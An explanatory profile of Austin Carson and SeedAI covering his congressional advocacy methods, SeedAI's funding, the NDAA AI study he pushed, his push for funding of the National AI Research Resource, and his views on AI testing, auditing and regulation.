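# Austin Carson's positions on US AI policy, regulation and competitiveness

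## Who is Austin Carson, and how does he try to change what Congress knows about AI?

Austin Carson is the founder and president of SeedAI, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works to widen access to artificial intelligence (AI) and to inform federal policy on it. Before starting it in 2021, he spent about six and a half years as a congressional aide, ran a technology think tank, and set up the Washington office of NVIDIA, the company whose chips are used to train most AI models. He advises congressional offices, organizes events where members of the public try out AI systems, and has asked Congress to fund computing that researchers across the country could share. He is a different person from Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who comments on many of the same bills.

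### From Capitol Hill to NVIDIA

Carson began in congressional press work. In Tech'ed Up's *No, Your Computer Isn't Listening to You*, a 2022 podcast episode, he said that he was the "token nerd" of every office he worked in, and that his first legislative director (the aide who runs a member's policy work) got so tired of hearing about technology that he gave Carson the subject. Carson advised Representative Blake Farenthold and later became legislative director for Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee. He also co-founded the Congressional Tech Staff Association, a bipartisan group for aides who handle technology. The think tank TechFreedom mentioned the association when it announced that it had hired him from McCaul's office as its first executive director. His Stanford HAI and NVIDIA biographies, both titled *Austin Carson*, call the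 think tank the Technology Freedom Institute.

Carson went to NVIDIA with an idea for a project much like SeedAI, and the company offered him a job instead. He stayed three and a half years, and near the end he worked on a project that he has treated as a template ever since. An NVIDIA co-founder wanted to give money to his old university, the University of Florida. The gift, perhaps partly from the company, came to "like 70 or a hundred million dollars or something", as Carson put it on Tech'ed Up, and the state and the university added a large investment of their own. The money paid for a powerful computer, new researchers and teachers, and courses that nearby colleges with fewer resources could adopt. The university also had a lot of healthcare data and the legal agreements needed to use it.

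Carson took Florida as evidence that serious AI work could take root in more places than people in the industry had assumed. The ingredients also seemed standard enough to copy elsewhere, with adjustments for each community. But a company that sells the computers is badly placed to bring everyone else together, so he left. SeedAI launched in October 2021, according to TheBridge's *Austin Carson*, about a year before ChatGPT's release. Acquaintances in Washington told him that AI was too narrow a subject for a nonprofit.

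Part of SeedAI's public work is red-teaming, which means deliberately probing an AI system to find failures, harms or security weaknesses. Testing is broader and covers any trial of a system against a task or standard, including measuring how often its answers are right. Red teams often find problems. A Pentagon pilot with chatbots for military medicine, for example, found more than 800 vulnerabilities, MeriTalk reported. SeedAI co-organized a red-teaming contest at DEF CON, the hacker convention, in August 2023. In *Written Comments* to a Senate forum that autumn, Carson said SeedAI had worked with the White House to bring in hundreds of students from community colleges and historically black colleges, and had paid for them to take part.

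### Who pays for SeedAI

SeedAI's revenue grew from $87,380 in 2021 to $203,000 in 2022, about $1.49 million in 2023 and about $2.59 million in 2024, according to the tax data in Siviq's *Seedai Inc*. All of the 2024 revenue came from contributions.

Open Philanthropy, a large backer of work on risks from AI, is the SeedAI funder with the clearest public record. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, lists a $1.5 million grant for SeedAI to hire senior operations staff, hold events and form a "policy shop" that would develop policy and answer requests from policymakers. Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* (2025) records a second grant of $1,610,178 in March 2025 for general support, including work on how to test and evaluate AI and on speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to others. The second grant equals more than 60 percent of everything SeedAI took in during 2024.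 Both grants fall under Open Philanthropy's program on potential risks from advanced AI, although Carson more often describes SeedAI's purpose as access and opportunity.

It is harder to establish whether AI companies also give money, because the public copies of SeedAI's returns withhold donors' names. The returns do give some indication of how concentrated the giving is, since a charity must add up the amounts that large private donors each give beyond 2 percent of its total support. For 2021 that sum was $68,600 out of $70,000 in contributions, exactly what a single $70,000 donor would produce. By the end of 2024 it had reached $1.71 million out of $4.35 million raised over four years, according to Siviq's data, and it excludes gifts that arrive through public charities. A few donors therefore account for a good deal of SeedAI's funding. Carson told the Senate that SeedAI had partnered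 with "a variety of leading AI companies", which could mean that they provided money, staff time or access to models.

SeedAI's clearest tie to an AI developer is board member Jack Clark, whom AI for Good's *Commissioner — Jack Clark* lists as co-founder and Head of Public Benefit at Anthropic. SeedAI's first tax return and its 2024 return both list him as secretary. Anthropic has a stake in how the government tests and regulates AI. The 2024 return counts five of the six voting board members as independent, but the tax form's definition of independence concerns pay from the charity and business dealings with it. A director can therefore count as independent while working for a company with an interest in the charity's policy work.

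Carson doesn't hide any of this, and he recommends Clark's newsletter at almost every opportunity. Speaking more generally about independence, he said in 2022 that SeedAI has no shareholders to answer to and can change its opinions when given a good reason. Having no shareholders protects SeedAI from investor pressure, but it does less to limit the influence of a large funder or a well-connected director. There are grounds for asking about that influence, but nothing in these records shows that a donor or director has dictated a position.

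At the end of 2024, SeedAI also owed Carson $411,669, more than its total assets of $296,862. He had lent it the money as capital, with the board's approval. Charity Navigator's *Seedai Inc* gives SeedAI no credit on its measures for loans to or from officers and for posting the tax form online. The loan is better evidence of how much SeedAI has depended on its founder than of anyone taking money out.

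### How he approaches congressional staff

Carson explained his method in *Building AI Across America* (2022), a talk hosted by Quorum, a public-affairs software company. He gave it shortly before ChatGPT appeared, when few congressional offices had reason to think about language models.

Carson starts by finding out what people already know and what they need to know. This is hard because staff hide what they don't know. He admitted doing this himself when, as his office's supposed AI expert, he met real experts, felt embarrassed, and tried to seem smart.

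He then sorts the staff by how interested they are in AI. Some are "true nerds" who will happily meet any researcher he brings. Even they have probably sat through a few meetings and prepared for a hearing or two while keeping up with a dozen other subjects, and Carson said he had often made the mistake of forgetting this. Other aides are curious but will not spend much time on AI, and they want a rough idea of how it works and what it is good for. The rest do not care. They do not need a visit from a company's director of research, and one may not even help, but a compelling argument with a clear benefit can still persuade them.

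The benefit has to match what the aide is already trying to do. Carson named the needs of the district, the boss's ambitions and the aide's own career, and he would add what the committee and party leaders want and what other members from the same state are doing. He puts special weight on constituents. He looks for someone in the district who is already doing what the member of Congress wants to support, and works out a plan with that person first, which takes more than bringing a local member of a trade association to a meeting. Carson called this slow process a pain.

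Carson's rule is that material should be "crackable and then accurate," meaning that a reader must be able to get into it quickly and see what it means for them. He used to tell company lawyers this. He also banned colleagues at NVIDIA from telling congressional offices to use them as a resource, a line he said he heard about 50 times a week as an aide.

Carson also advises outside groups to put effort into the bodies that many offices already rely on, such as the Congressional AI Caucus (a group of members interested in the subject) and the staff association he helped to found. SeedAI followed this advice by running its AI Across America forums with the caucus, first at Stanford and then on the South Side of Chicago. Carson's former boss, McCaul, was then the caucus's vice chair and, Carson said, about to become its chair.

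The last part of Carson's method is to act early and make small changes. He thinks an honest effort to teach can get past some of the partisanship when nobody has yet taken a side. Where there is little existing law, small changes have a large effect, such as a line on how an agency evaluates a system, a decision about who sits on a panel, or a few extra staff. He prefers these to a large bill that gives opponents something to rally against.

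His example was the testbed, a controlled setting with computing, data and people for trying out an AI system in a realistic use. Safety researchers want testbeds to study large models in context. Companies and colleges want nearly the same computers, data and staff to build products and train students. One proposal can therefore serve people who would fight over a safety bill or an industry subsidy, and a senator from Alabama can hope that a testbed will be built in that state.

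Carson's account of how busy people learn is sensible, and he has been one of those people himself. But whoever simplifies a subject also chooses what to leave out, and the aides who most need the short version are the least able to notice what is missing. Carson did say that the material must be accurate, and he tries to put companies, students, researchers and officials in the same room, which should catch some errors. Small provisions have a similar weakness, because those that avoid a partisan fight may also avoid scrutiny.

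There is also little evidence on whether the teaching works. Carson told the Senate that SeedAI's events had informed "hundreds of lawmakers and policymakers", but that figure counts the people reached and gives little indication of what they learned or did differently.

The method also makes teaching hard to distinguish from lobbying. Carson guessed that lobbying had never been more than about 3 percent of his work, since a well-prepared idea tends to advance without it. The distinction matters legally for a charity, which may educate freely but lobby only within limits. SeedAI reported no lobbying on its returns for 2021 and 2024, but Carson's best-known example of success involved taking proposed legal text to members of Congress.

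### The defense-bill amendment

That example concerns the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the military. Because Congress passes it every year, people try to attach provisions that would never get a vote on their own. This has become more common with AI. LawAI, a legal research group, calls the NDAA one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy, and points to the fiscal 2026 act's provision for a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI.

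An authorization creates a program or directs an agency to do something, and it may name a sum that Congress is allowed to spend, but the money comes through a separate appropriations law. *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023) covers both kinds of bill for fiscal 2024. For one small Air Force item, research on secure connections among autonomous machines, the House defense bill authorized $3 million and the Senate's authorized $5 million, but neither the Senate committee's spending bill nor the one the House passed provided any money.

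Carson explained how his amendment came about in *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government* (2025), a five-minute talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI. Around 2017, while running a think tank, he and a colleague wanted the government to examine what happens when language models sit on top of important streams of data and recommend decisions. They chose the military because its systems operate in what it calls a contested environment, where capable adversaries are always trying to break them. He thinks broad proposals fail, and he mentioned California's SB 1047 as one that began from too large a question. So they narrowed theirs to the risks of several language models interacting on top of decision-support systems in a contested environment, which an agency could study.

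They aimed the text at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, because it takes on questions nobody else is asking. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, pushed it, and it almost passed, but then DARPA objected. Carson says the agency dislikes working on anything that others have already tried, and dislikes being told what to work on even more. He concluded that you should study an agency's temperament before you write it into a bill. A second attempt also failed, because people still did not know what he was talking about.

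In the third year, he said, senators were holding the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings with invited experts in autumn 2023, and the idea of AI agents was starting to catch on. With DARPA still annoyed, the campaign redirected the text to the office of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), and it passed. Carson later heard that DARPA had meanwhile started its own program on the subject.

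The enacted law supports the middle of Carson's account well. Section 1545 of the fiscal 2024 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), orders a study of weaknesses in military uses of AI. The study must cover individual foundation models, meaning large models adaptable to many tasks, as well as how several AI applications interact and how that affects the Pentagon's ability to detect "new, complex, and emergent behavior among individual agents". It must also assess whether decision-support systems can survive in a contested environment and whether anyone can trace what they did. The overlap with the question Carson says he wrote is too specific to be a coincidence.

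Section 1545 required a briefing from the CDAO within 180 days and a final report from the Secretary of Defense within a year, by December 2024. Carson spoke of such delays with exasperation, and concluded that advocates have to start years before a problem becomes urgent. He did not say whether the report, due some weeks before his talk, had arrived. The section provides no money of its own, but it calls for a list of research gaps that the Pentagon is not funding, or not funding enough.

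The rest depends on Carson's word. The enacted law does not mention him, SeedAI, Khanna or DARPA, and it contains no trace of the earlier version that named DARPA. He also describes a three-year campaign, but his story covers more than six years, from 2017 to the signing of the law in December 2023. He may be counting the three annual defense bills from 2021 to 2023 and treating the earlier period as preparation. That would fit his remark that the forums came in "year three", but he does not say so.

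The forums can hardly explain why the study moved to the CDAO, because they began after the Senate had passed its version of the bill. Kaushik and colleagues list the study in that version as section 6098, already assigned to the CDAO. The Senate passed the bill in July 2023, and the first forum met in September. The forums may still have helped the provision survive the final negotiations between the two chambers.

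Carson's largest claim has the least evidence behind it. He credits DARPA's program in large part to the years of pushing, and he offers it as proof that a campaign can change an agency even when the bill itself is imperfect. That is possible, since officials have to read an amendment to fend it off. But he did not name the program, he learned of it secondhand, and nobody at DARPA had told him where it came from. He also describes DARPA as an agency that prizes its own ideas and resents instruction, so it might well have reached the subject on its own, especially once much of the field was talking about agents. A program announcement or an official's recollection that mentioned the amendment would largely settle the question.

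## What did he ask the Senate to fund in 2023, and what came of it?

In autumn 2023 Carson asked the Senate to put $2.6 billion into the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared national supply of computing, data, tools and training for AI research. NAIRR never received the large upfront funding he wanted, but a modest version now exists. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill to make it permanent.

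He made the request at the second AI Insight Forum, which was about innovation. Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine of these forums with more than 150 experts, according to the policy roadmap they later published as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. The senators moderated the discussions and encouraged their guests to challenge one another.

*Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, released by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, names 18 contributors, including Carson. The others included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Aidan Gomez of the AI developer Cohere, and an executive vice president of the chipmaker Micron. Derrick Johnson of the NAACP, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's technology institute, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI,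 a nonprofit that builds open models, also took part.

Carson made three recommendations in his written statement. The first was to bring AI tools and training directly to communities that might not otherwise get them, along with coaches and investors who could help turn local ideas into working applications. His example was an event SeedAI was planning in Greenwood, a historic Black neighborhood of Tulsa. Participants would red-team AI systems and test uses that mattered to Black residents, and the organizers would introduce the most promising projects to local funders.

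His second recommendation, the only one with a stated cost, was the NAIRR. This federated national infrastructure for AI research would let researchers use separately owned sites as one system. The third was a set of open, affordable platforms where more people could learn about AI and experiment with it. He wanted these built on open-source models and able to run on any company's cloud, so that colleges and towns could make their own versions. He thought this infrastructure could also be used for auditing, public red-teaming and research on open model weights.

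### How the NAIRR would work

The NAIRR Task Force, not Carson, produced the design. Congress ordered a plan in 2020, and the task force's 12 members, from government, universities and private organizations, delivered it in January 2023 as *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). SeedAI hosted a launch event for the report.

Under that plan, researchers would find computing, datasets, testbeds, software and training through a single online portal. Partner organizations would supply these as services, and federal agencies would select and fund the partners through competitions. The computing would range from ordinary servers to supercomputers and commercial clouds. An independent organization would run the portal and allocate the resources without having to own all the machines. Research with legally protected data would take place in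 a secure zone, separate from the open one.

The task force wanted to admit researchers and students at American universities and nonprofits, and also startups and small businesses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), which would put the NAIRR into law, is somewhat stricter about companies. As introduced, it admits small businesses only if they have received federal funding, although officials may add other categories. It also admits federal agencies and federally funded research centers, and it bars anyone who works for certain foreign governments. The operator may charge fees but must keep a free tier.

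Carson wanted linked regional sites because AI talent was concentrated in a few companies, mostly in Silicon Valley, while capable people elsewhere lacked the equipment to test their ideas. He had described a way to pay for much of this in a 2022 talk for Quorum. The CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress had passed that summer, subsidized chip factories and also set up programs for research and regional development. Carson argued that if those programs built testbeds around the country, the testbeds could supply most of the NAIRR's computing, and the government would need only a smaller central piece to join them. He thought this would avoid a fight over billions of dollars for one big system, like the fight over JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract that the government canceled after a long legal battle between bidders.

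He thought the connections between sites would make them valuable, but he wanted each site to have a substantial tie to the people it served. He said some people he respected disagreed with parts of this, but he didn't give their reasons.

The plan is politically clever, but Carson didn't estimate how much computing the testbeds would have. The amount matters because the task force wanted the NAIRR both to serve a large number of users and to train models that need a great deal of computing. Scattered sites are well suited to serving many users. But training a very large model usually takes thousands of chips working closely together, so that work would probably fall to the central part he hoped to keep small.

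The plan also depended on money that Congress had not yet provided. The 2022 law funded the chip subsidies but left many of the science programs to later spending bills. In May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group still listed the technology directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's regional technology hubs among the accounts that Congress had not fully funded.

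One of those hubs, for autonomous technology in Tulsa, came close to what Carson had described. Denzel Wilson, SeedAI's grassroots program manager, told a Senate subcommittee on the workforce in September 2024 that the hub had won $51 million from the Commerce Department (Wilson 2024, *Testimony of Denzel Wilson*). He said SeedAI would advise a local partner on a project that included obtaining high-performance computers, and he called partnerships like this the "last-mile" components of the NAIRR.

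Most of Wilson's testimony was about training. He was the first graduate of Houston Community College's applied AI degree, and he reported that SeedAI had given more than $90,000 in small grants across nine colleges and universities. He also asked senators to pass the CREATE AI Act and fully fund the NAIRR. He correctly gave the task force's estimate as $2.6 billion over six years, but in closing he asked for "$2.6 billion a year for six years", or $15.6 billion, almost certainly by mistake.

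### Was $2.6 billion the right price?

The estimate averages about $433 million a year. The NAIRR Task Force set aside $2.25 billion of the total for resources, in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart. The resources bought in each round would last six years. The organization running the system would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million a year.

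Carson thought the total was probably too low, because generative AI was developing quickly and attracting a lot of venture capital. The first reason is better, because the task force based its figures on recent equipment costs and what researchers then needed, and published them only about two months after ChatGPT appeared. Venture investment is a poor guide to what a university laboratory needs, since it reflects how much companies are willing to spend.

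A comparison with a single university also supports him. The American Institute of Physics reported that Chaouki Abdallah, an executive at Georgia Tech, said his university was spending around $200 million a year on AI-related research and still struggled to meet demand for computing. The whole NAIRR would spend about twice that in an average year.

Carson wanted Congress to provide the full sum upfront and outside yearly appropriations, as it had done for semiconductors. The unfunded science accounts in the same law are a good argument for this, since they show how easily an approved program can be left waiting for money. Abdallah also urged Congress to make long-term commitments. With upfront funding, though, lawmakers would give up some of their yearly control over a program whose technology changes fast. The NAIRR would also still need money after the sixth year, because its machines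 wear out and have to be replaced.

To justify the expense, Carson wrote that a fully working NAIRR would probably match the economic and national security benefits of the CHIPS Act "dollar for dollar." The chip funding came to about $52 billion, 20 times the cost of the NAIRR, so the NAIRR would need to produce only a twentieth of the benefits to match that return.

Even so, he offered no evidence for it. His statement doesn't estimate either program's benefits, and the CHIPS Act was little more than a year old, so nobody could yet have measured what its factories were worth. The benefits also differ in kind, because people can count a chip factory's output, while shared computing produces discoveries and trained researchers, often years later and in places that are hard to trace. To support the claim, Carson would have needed some estimate of how much useful research would happen only because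 the NAIRR existed. The NAIRR may well be a good investment, but the comparison with CHIPS gives no independent reason to think so.

### The Senate roadmap and the pilot

In May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group released its roadmap, which recommended much of what Carson had asked for. The senators called on Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, fund the NAIRR, and expand it so that all 50 states could take part in AI research. They also proposed emergency appropriations, which would have provided money outside the usual yearly process, and prize-style "grand challenges", which Carson had also suggested in his statement. They wanted total federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year.

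Three of the four forum hosts already supported the NAIRR when Carson spoke. Heinrich, Young and Rounds had sponsored the first CREATE AI Act in July 2023, before any of the forums met, and Heinrich had also helped to establish the task force. Carson's statement added outside support and an aggressive way of paying for the project, but the roadmap does not show that he changed anyone's mind.

Meanwhile, NSF had begun a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. Wilson counted 12 other federal agencies and 26 outside organizations as partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Carson's former employer, NVIDIA, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). The Trump administration kept the project, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more partnerships with companies through the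 NAIRR.

In September 2026 NSF took a further step toward making the pilot permanent without waiting for Congress, awarding $35 million over five years for an operations center that the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will lead with a partner in Texas. The operations center will coordinate the organizations that supply resources and train and support users. Its $7 million a year is far below the $55 million or more that the task force had budgeted for a similar job, and the task force's figure did not include the computing itself.

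### The CREATE AI Act

The 2023 bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee but went no further. Senator Martin Heinrich did put $30 million for the NAIRR into a Senate spending bill for fiscal 2025, according to his office's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*. That would have been about 7 percent of the average annual amount in the task force's plan.

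Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the bill in the House in March 2025, changing it to let the NAIRR accept cash, services and property from private donors. According to MeriTalk's *House Members Take Another Swing at CREATE AI Act*, the new version would rely on contributions from industry and federal agencies instead of requiring new federal funding. The bill left Congress free to appropriate money, but it named no sum and made the NAIRR's resources "subject to the availability of appropriations".

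The Senate sponsors introduced their bill on April 29, 2026, and this time Carson endorsed it by name. In *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), published by Senator Todd Young's office, Carson didn't mention funding. He said that limited access to computing, data and tools was holding AI back, and that putting the NAIRR into law would help "students, researchers, scientists, startups, and established businesses alike". Including established businesses is a stretch, because Heinrich's office described the bill's users as people at universities, nonprofits and federally funded agencies, and the House version admits only certain small businesses. Larger companies might gain indirectly, from new research or better-trained recruits.

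On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved the House bill 29 to 0, after adopting a substitute text from Obernolte. The committee's page on the bill, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), lists SeedAI among the endorsers. The "Carson" quoted welcoming the vote in MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* is Brad Carson, not Austin Carson.

The CREATE AI Act then stalled. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The House then left Washington until after the November elections, according to McDaniel (2026) in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. By early December there was no sign of a floor vote on the bill in either chamber. MeriTalk noted that Congress had until the end of the month to pass it before both versions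 expired and sponsors had to start again.

In 2023 Carson asked for guaranteed money in advance, but SeedAI now supports a House bill whose sponsors advertise that it avoids a "massive new federal expenditure". In *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), the Computing Research Association warned that without appropriations NSF would have to take money from its other work to run the NAIRR, and that private gifts were unlikely to make up the difference. It also asked whether keeping such a program going without federal support would be prudent.

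Carson's endorsement can reasonably be defended. Wilson called authorization "a critical first step", and a permanent NAIRR would at least give supporters something to fund later. The endorsement also fits Carson's preference for small changes that can pass. The bill would make it harder for NSF to abandon the program it has built, because Congress would have ordered the agency to run it. But the bill would provide only the legal structure, and Carson has not publicly explained his move from guaranteed funding to donations.

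### Would large companies capture it?

The donations also strengthen an objection that Carson reported in 2022. Some critics of the NAIRR said a large company would inevitably capture it, or that it would support the wrong kinds of research. They saw it as incompatible with the AI Bill of Rights, the White House's newly published principles for protecting the public. The worry persisted after the pilot began, when Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reported critics' warnings that the plan meant investing taxpayers' money in Big Tech companies.

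Carson answered that he broadly shared the critics' principles, but that principles alone could not show whether a particular system was safe. Experts at a federal workshop had repeatedly told him that everything depended on where and how people used the technology. He argued that researchers and the public therefore needed somewhere to test it, and that the NAIRR could help provide that.

This is a good argument for building shared infrastructure, but it leaves open who would control it. His plan for regional testbeds addresses that better, because one company would find it harder to dominate many sites with different owners than a single national cloud. He also did not mind companies making money from the work, as long as they cooperated and did not try to seize the project. A company could follow that rule and still gain a lot of influence. For example, if it donates computing credits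 or access to its models, researchers may build their projects around its products and find it hard to switch.

The House bill, as introduced, contains some protection. NSF would have to choose the operator through an open competition, and a "significant percentage" of the computing would go to projects on subjects such as safety, privacy and ethics. But the bill would require public disclosure only of the categories of sources that supplied the resources, not of each donor or the size of its gift. It would also exempt the NAIRR's advisory committees, which would include company representatives, from the federal law that generally requires such committees to meet in public.

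## How does he think AI should be tested and regulated?

Carson thinks existing law should deal with the obvious harms from AI. For harder cases, he wants people to test a system in the setting where they will use it, with the people it affects taking part. He has also called for independent auditors and shared findings, and supports a stronger federal testing office. He has said much less about what an AI company should have to do, or what should happen to one that refuses.

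### Plain harms and hard cases

He set out this argument in a 2022 talk for Quorum, shortly after the White House published its AI Bill of Rights. Carson agreed with most of the document. He said AI should "unquestionably" be safe and trustworthy, and that people should probably have some recourse against its decisions. He was less sure that a human should adjudicate in every case. He also passed on a complaint he had heard mostly from industry, that the White House had asked for too little feedback and then produced a far more substantial document than people expected.

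Carson saw no need to wait for new tests before acting on some harms. When a system openly discriminates, as in housing cases that had already emerged, he thought officials should enforce the existing law against it.

Other harms depend on details that outsiders can't see, and for these he wanted testbeds that included the people affected, who could supply information that experts lack. He pointed out that AI was unlikely to recommend that white men like him be jailed more often or refused loans. He guessed that he had failed to consider 20, 30 or even 40 percent of the things other people worried about.

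The division between plain and hard cases is sensible, but the two overlap more than he suggested. Someone usually has to compare a tenant-screening program's decisions across many applicants to find out whether it discriminates. Enforcing an old law can therefore require the same testing that he reserved for the hard cases.

Carson worried most about language models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, was then writing a framework for managing AI risks, and he described one of its panels on testing and validation. Validating a system means showing that it works properly in its intended use. One panelist said they would never agree to validate a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, because too much was going on inside it to know what it would do. Another said validation might be possible, but the model would be obsolete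 before anyone finished. Carson said the panel agreed that this was unfortunate and moved on. He was dismayed that experts accepted having no proper way to check such a powerful technology while companies were rushing to sell it.

Testbeds are a better answer to the first panelist than to the second. Nobody can check a general-purpose model in every possible use, but a hospital can check whether it gives safe answers to the questions the hospital's own nurses ask. That result is out of date once the developer replaces the model, so the hospital needs to be able to repeat the test, which is a good reason to prefer permanent testbeds to one-off studies.

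### Auditors and a place to pool their findings

By autumn 2023 Carson expected independent auditors to do much of the work of understanding advanced AI. In his statement to the Senate forum, he said they would need somewhere to combine their findings with company disclosures and the results of government inquiries. Combining audits could show that the same failure keeps appearing in different companies' models, which would give regulators a specific problem to write a rule about.

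A body he called a "National AI Advisory Committee 2.0" would help with this. The original committee, which grew out of a 2020 law, is a panel of outside experts that advises the government. Carson's version would bring in more people from local communities, help the auditing field develop, and connect research with regulation, so that rules would be "grounded in a robust fact pattern and practically implementable". He didn't say whether the new committee could demand documents from companies or decide which auditors were competent.

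Some information is too sensitive to publish, because it would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Carson suggested that the NAIRR could handle confidential exchanges among agencies, research institutions and AI companies. It could also give researchers "structured access" to models, which generally means they can study a model under controlled conditions without getting a copy.

Carson's plans relied on open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are released publicly. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, study it, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. If the risks of releasing weights came to outweigh the benefits, he wrote, the NAIRR could also serve as a "semi-public environment" for research on safety and on this kind of hostile retraining.

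This is a reasonable middle position, but it leaves the hardest decision open. Carson did not say how to judge whether the risks outweigh the benefits, or who should do so. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so his fallback depends on someone evaluating the model before release and persuading or forcing the developer to hold it back.

Auditors also need a reason to be strict. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) examined an Illinois law that requires audits of advanced AI developers but leaves each developer to pay its own auditor. He expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that AI safety claims still relied entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they had picked.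 It proposed an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Three years earlier, Carson had seen the need for a place to pool findings, but his statement offered no way to keep evaluators independent.

### What the DEF CON contest was for

Carson wanted the public to do some AI testing alongside professionals. His main demonstration that this could work was the 2023 red-teaming contest at DEF CON, where thousands of people probed language models from several companies. He told the Senate that such events can find problems that directly inform safety work at AI labs, and can prepare people to take part in debates about AI policy.

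In his plan, local contests around the country would feed public leaderboards, which would rank models by how well they met "the range of Americans' concerns" about safety and values. He hoped open-source developers would compete to reach the top.

The contest showed that many people will take part and that companies will let strangers attack their models. It is less clear whether the models improved, because Carson gives the number of participants in his statement but doesn't mention any flaw that a company fixed as a result. Volunteers are also better at finding some problems than others. A student from Tulsa may notice that a chatbot gets her neighborhood's history wrong when a specialist would miss it, but she is unlikely to know whether its instructions for growing a pathogen would work. The leaderboards would also be hard to score, because Americans disagree about values and someone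 would have to decide how much each concern counts.

### SB 1047, federal purchasing and the states

Carson contrasted his own narrow amendment to a defense bill with SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In his 2025 talk for FAR.AI, Carson said bills like SB 1047 start from a question like "can we just make a department that looks at foundation models?"

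He also thought SB 1047 came too late to avoid a fight. Companies already understood the field better than the government did and had a lot to lose, so the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others got "really fired up".

His description doesn't fit SB 1047 very well, because the bill mainly aimed to put duties on companies. His political judgment has held up better, but only partly. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable ones, so legislators can still act after an industry has organized. But Bullock says California's law is deliberately light and imposes very few obligations, as one would expect from Carson's preference for smaller measures.

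Kauffman's *Congress urged to act as AI policy crossroads nears*, an article about a podcast interview, reports that by August 2025 Carson was recommending a different place to start, federal purchasing. He called it "the most straightforward way" to see whether a standard "can even emerge". An agency can write a requirement into a contract, and companies that want the business have to meet it. If they can't, or if the agency can't tell whether they have, the government learns, without imposing the standard on the whole country, that it doesn't work.

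But purchasing rules affect only companies that want to sell to the government, and they may do little about a model's risks before it goes on sale. They could also favor large companies. Sarah Beth Jansen, a longtime Washington adviser who appeared beside Carson, said that small AI firms already struggle to get into the federal procurement system. Extra testing would make that harder unless the government helped pay for it or provided a place to do it.

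Carson also praised Utah's regulatory sandbox, an arrangement that lets companies try out products under supervision, often with relaxed rules. Utah brought local stakeholders together to work out safeguards for mental health applications, then wrote the model into state law. Carson said this gave people "space to create both enablement and safety". Utah's approach is close to what he had asked for in 2022, since the state focused on one use of AI and involved people who knew about it before settling the rules. Passing the law shows that Utah's officials liked the result, but not that people who use the applications are safer.

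In the same interview, he warned that 50 inconsistent state laws would be untenable. This is hard to fully reconcile with his praise for Utah, because states that run their own experiments will sometimes reach different answers. He didn't say which differences he would accept.

Congress could remove the differences through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Earlier that summer the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, after the pause's supporters had shortened it from ten years to five and tied it to broadband money, as LawAI recounts. It was Jansen who warned against blanket preemption in the interview. She wanted states to be free to explore without fear that the federal government would stop them.

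Carson does not appear to have taken a public position on preemption. President Trump used similar language in a December 2025 executive order, which called for one national standard instead of "50 discordant State ones", according to WLF (2026), a legal advocacy group. But someone who dislikes inconsistent laws could want Congress to override the states, set a minimum standard that they can exceed, or help them coordinate.

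### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Carson has taken a clear position on one bill about testing, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) reintroduced on February 26, 2026. The bill would give a firm legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests advanced models and was formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

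*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) describes a bill under which CAISI would work with companies and other agencies on voluntary standards. CAISI would also develop benchmarks, evaluations and guidance on documenting AI systems. NIST, NSF and the Department of Energy would set up testbeds with private companies, where developers could examine what their systems can and cannot do. The bill also provides for prize competitions, public datasets and cooperation with allies on standards.

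Austin Carson endorsed the bill in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of supporting statements from Senator Todd Young's office that also includes one from Brad Carson. Austin Carson wrote that "the foundation of American AI leadership is institutional, not just industrial". He called the bill's center, testbeds and prizes "connective tissue" between government, industry and researchers, and predicted that their value would compound over decades.

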